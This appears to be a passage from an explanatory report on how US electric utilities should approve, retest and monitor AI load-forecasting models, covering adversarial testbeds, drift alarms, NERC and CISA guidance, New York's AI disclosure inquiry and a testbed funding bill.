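| Signed by | Head of grid operations, with the written agreement of the head of cybersecurity |
| Expires | After 12 months, or sooner if the model, its inputs or its use changes, or if either forecast's error exceeds its previous maximum |

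CISA wants senior leaders, technical specialists and cybersecurity staff to help govern AI, but does not specify who should approve a particular model. The head of grid operations is a good choice because that person would be accountable for a blackout. Vendors should not approve their own models because they have an interest in the sale. The testers should not give approval either, because they can measure the model's error but have no authority to accept the risk for the utility.

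After the signature, the utility should test the model in stages before putting it into use. CISA recommends starting on equipment built for testing, then moving to a more realistic system that is still separate from operations, and only then testing in production. The utility could run forecaster B alongside the old forecast for a month before planners act on B's forecasts.

### Why a test result expires

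CISA advises operators to keep refining their models with new operational data. This can make a model more accurate, but retraining also changes its parameters, so a model that resisted an attack in its last robustness test may no longer resist it.

A result can also become outdated when the data drift, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a new data centre makes demand harder to predict, and the simpler forecast's largest error rises from 45 to 55 MW. The largest possible shortfall is then 95 MW, which is more than the reserve.

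Vendors can change a model without the utility noticing. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, from the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, warns that an update can alter the recommendation an operator sees without going through the utility's change process. An employee can have a similar effect by connecting an approved tool to a new data source. A change to any of the six factors that the Department of Energy lists for Stormbreaker, which include the instructions and tools, is a reason to retest a language model or agent.

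CISA says vendors should tell customers if they find signs that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. It also wants operators to control when AI features are switched on. A utility should ask for both in its purchase contracts, along with advance notice of every model update.

New attacks can make an old score too high even if nothing in the utility has changed. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft update of its attack taxonomy that focuses on AI agents, with comments open until 18 December. A utility that tested an agent against the attacks in the 2025 edition should check whether the draft describes any that its tests left out.

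### Retesting and monitoring

A reasonable schedule for the invented forecaster would be:

| When | What to test |
|---|---|
| Before a retrained or updated version goes live | Clean accuracy, saved attacks and a new attack designed for the new version |
| Before connecting a new data source | The attacker model, then every test that the new source affects |
| Within a month of learning about a relevant new attack | That attack |
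| After an unexplained monitoring alarm | The inputs and the model version, then a full test if the cause is still unclear |
| Every 12 months, even if nothing has changed | Everything |

A model that can disconnect equipment should get a full test more often, perhaps every six months. A utility that retrains its model weekly could run a short automatic test each time and a full one every quarter. Even the short test should include a new attack.

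Between tests, the utility needs a record of the model's inputs and outputs. CISA recommends logging both, along with their times, and giving the AI its own identity in the logs so that investigators can tell its actions from those of a person or another machine. It also suggests statistical process control, which raises an alarm when a value moves outside its normal range.

Suppose forecaster B's evening error normally averages zero, with a standard deviation of 12 MW. An alarm at three standard deviations, or 36 MW, would go off by chance about once a year. If the forecast became 10 MW too low every evening, the alarm would go off only about once every two months. Averaging the error over 30 days reduces the standard deviation to 12/√30, or about 2.2 MW, so an alarm at 6.6 MW would usually catch the change. Errors on successive days tend to be similar, so a real utility would need a somewhat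 wider limit.

These alarms work better against drift than against a well-timed attack, because the utility learns the size of an error only after the evening is over. The 40 MW rule protects the utility beforehand.

The utility can also run the model on the same 100 saved inputs every week. A forecaster like this one should give the same answers each time, so a difference suggests that someone has changed the model. A language model's answers can vary between runs, so testers would have to compare success rates instead.

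### What standing a Mjölnir result has

A Mjölnir result provides evidence for a decision about a model but does not authorize its use. The Department of Energy did not announce a certificate, a passing score or a requirement to test, and it rejected "a single static threshold" for Stormbreaker.

A buyer can give a test result more weight by writing it into the contract. For example, a utility could refuse to pay for a forecasting model until the version it will receive keeps its error within 5 per cent against a stated attacker. The contract should specify the attacker, the error limit and the version, because even a model that failed every test would meet a requirement to be "tested on Mjölnir".

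A bad result could matter more than a good one. If a utility used a model that had failed testing and customers then lost power, a regulator might ask why the utility had used it. The written decision would show whether the utility had understood the risk and taken reasonable precautions.

### Rules and guidance for US utilities

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory reliability standards for the bulk-power system. Its Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards cover cybersecurity and can apply to AI through the systems it runs on or connects to. Ampyx Cyber picks out three that matter for AI:

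- CIP-004, on staff and training, raises the question of whether an agent can inherit a user's access rights.
- CIP-007, on system security, raises the question of whether the utility logs an agent's prompts and actions well enough to reconstruct an incident.
- CIP-010, on configuration changes, requires a comparison with a known baseline, but a vendor's update may change a model's behaviour without changing that baseline.

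If Ampyx Cyber is right about CIP-010, a utility could comply with the standard and still use an untested model. Some AI tools will fall outside the CIP standards, so the utility needs its own inventory and retesting rules.

NERC's latest AI-related proposals concern data centres as electricity consumers, not the models that utilities use. NERC sent the proposals to federal regulators in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reported that the October drafts would cover computing loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more.

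CISA's guidance addresses the deployment decision much more directly, but it is voluntary. It advises operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems and to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person involved. It also says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, and it favors sending data out of the OT network over giving AI a permanent connection into it. The guidance acknowledges that current international AI standards mostly concern ordinary IT, so a utility can't simply choose a standard for OT and follow it.

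NIST is working on more specific guidance. In *Concept Note*, Sheh and Stanley (2026) proposed a profile of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework for critical infrastructure that would stress robustness to attack, rigorous testing and systems that fail safely. One of their examples is a plant-monitoring model that checks whether conditions have moved outside "verified regions of validity". A load forecaster tested only up to 38 °C, for instance, should warn operators at 42 °C. The note does not name a testbed or set a passing score, and in April 2026 NIST was still inviting people on its *Concept Note* page to help develop the profile.

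NIST also has a draft on AI and cybersecurity in all sectors, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). It covers power grids that use AI to balance loads, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*. Comments closed on 30 January 2026.

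#### New York's inquiry

New York has gone further by requiring utilities to disclose their use of AI. On 17 September, the state's Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies and procedures, as Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* explains. Utilities will have to report twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The commission has so far opened an inquiry and has not inspected any models, although Walton (2026) called this an audit in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*.

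The commission's definition of AI includes systems that make predictions or recommendations, so it seems to cover a load forecaster as well as a chatbot. The commission will judge utilities' procedures against "commonly accepted AI Governance frameworks". A Mjölnir report could help a utility show that it tests its models, but the commission would probably also want to know what the utility did with the results.

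### The dispute over more testbeds

A bill in Congress, the *AI Cyber Grid Protection Resilient Development Act of 2026* (H.R. 7696; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would fund more testbeds. CISA and the Department of Homeland Security would give grants to universities and national laboratories to build "cyber-physical" testbeds, which combine computer systems with physical processes.

In *HR 7696 Introduced*, Patrick Coyle (2026), who blogs about chemical-plant security, expects opposition to the bill's cost. Coyle also predicts that the chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee will object because the bill bypasses that committee on what is really an energy programme. Coyle thinks the chair's objection is especially likely because Mjölnir "is already addressing these issues".

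The two projects do different things, however:

| | Mjölnir | Testbeds under H.R. 7696 |
|---|---|---|
| Target of the attack | An uploaded AI model | A grid |
| Purpose | Find and measure the model's weaknesses | Simulate grid-scale cyberattacks and train AI models safely |
| Run by | Livermore, with CESER | Universities, national laboratories or groups of them |
| Federal department in charge | Energy | Homeland Security |

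A grid-scale attack doesn't have to involve an AI model. For example, an intruder could use stolen passwords to open breakers at 50 substations. The bill's testbeds could simulate such an attack, but nothing in the Mjölnir announcement suggests that Mjölnir could. The announcement also doesn't mention training models.

The bill's new testbeds would overlap somewhat with existing work. Mjölnir is meant to show how attacks on models affect energy applications, and Stormbreaker, which came out a month after Coyle's post, tests agents in OT environments. But existing facilities such as the ARIES Cyber Range and Idaho's full-scale test grid are better evidence of duplication than Mjölnir. The bill does not require grant recipients to work with any of them, or to let utilities use the new testbeds.

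Coyle's point about committees is stronger. The bill gives the Department of Energy no part in running the programme, although its laboratories could apply for the money. Livermore could even seek a grant to add grid-scale simulation to its work.

The bill may also cost less than Coyle's figure of $100 million a year. The text authorises $100 million "for fiscal years 2026 through 2030", which most naturally means a total for the five years, or an average of $20 million a year. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate act.

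Pablo José Hernández, Puerto Rico's non-voting member of the House, introduced the bill on 25 February 2026. AIP's *AI Cyber Grid Protection Resilient Development Act of 2026* lists two co-sponsors, both Democrats. The bill went to the House subcommittee on cybersecurity on 26 February and had not advanced further by June, according to Congress Docket's *AI Cyber Grid Protection Resilient Development Act of 2026*. Unless it becomes law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.
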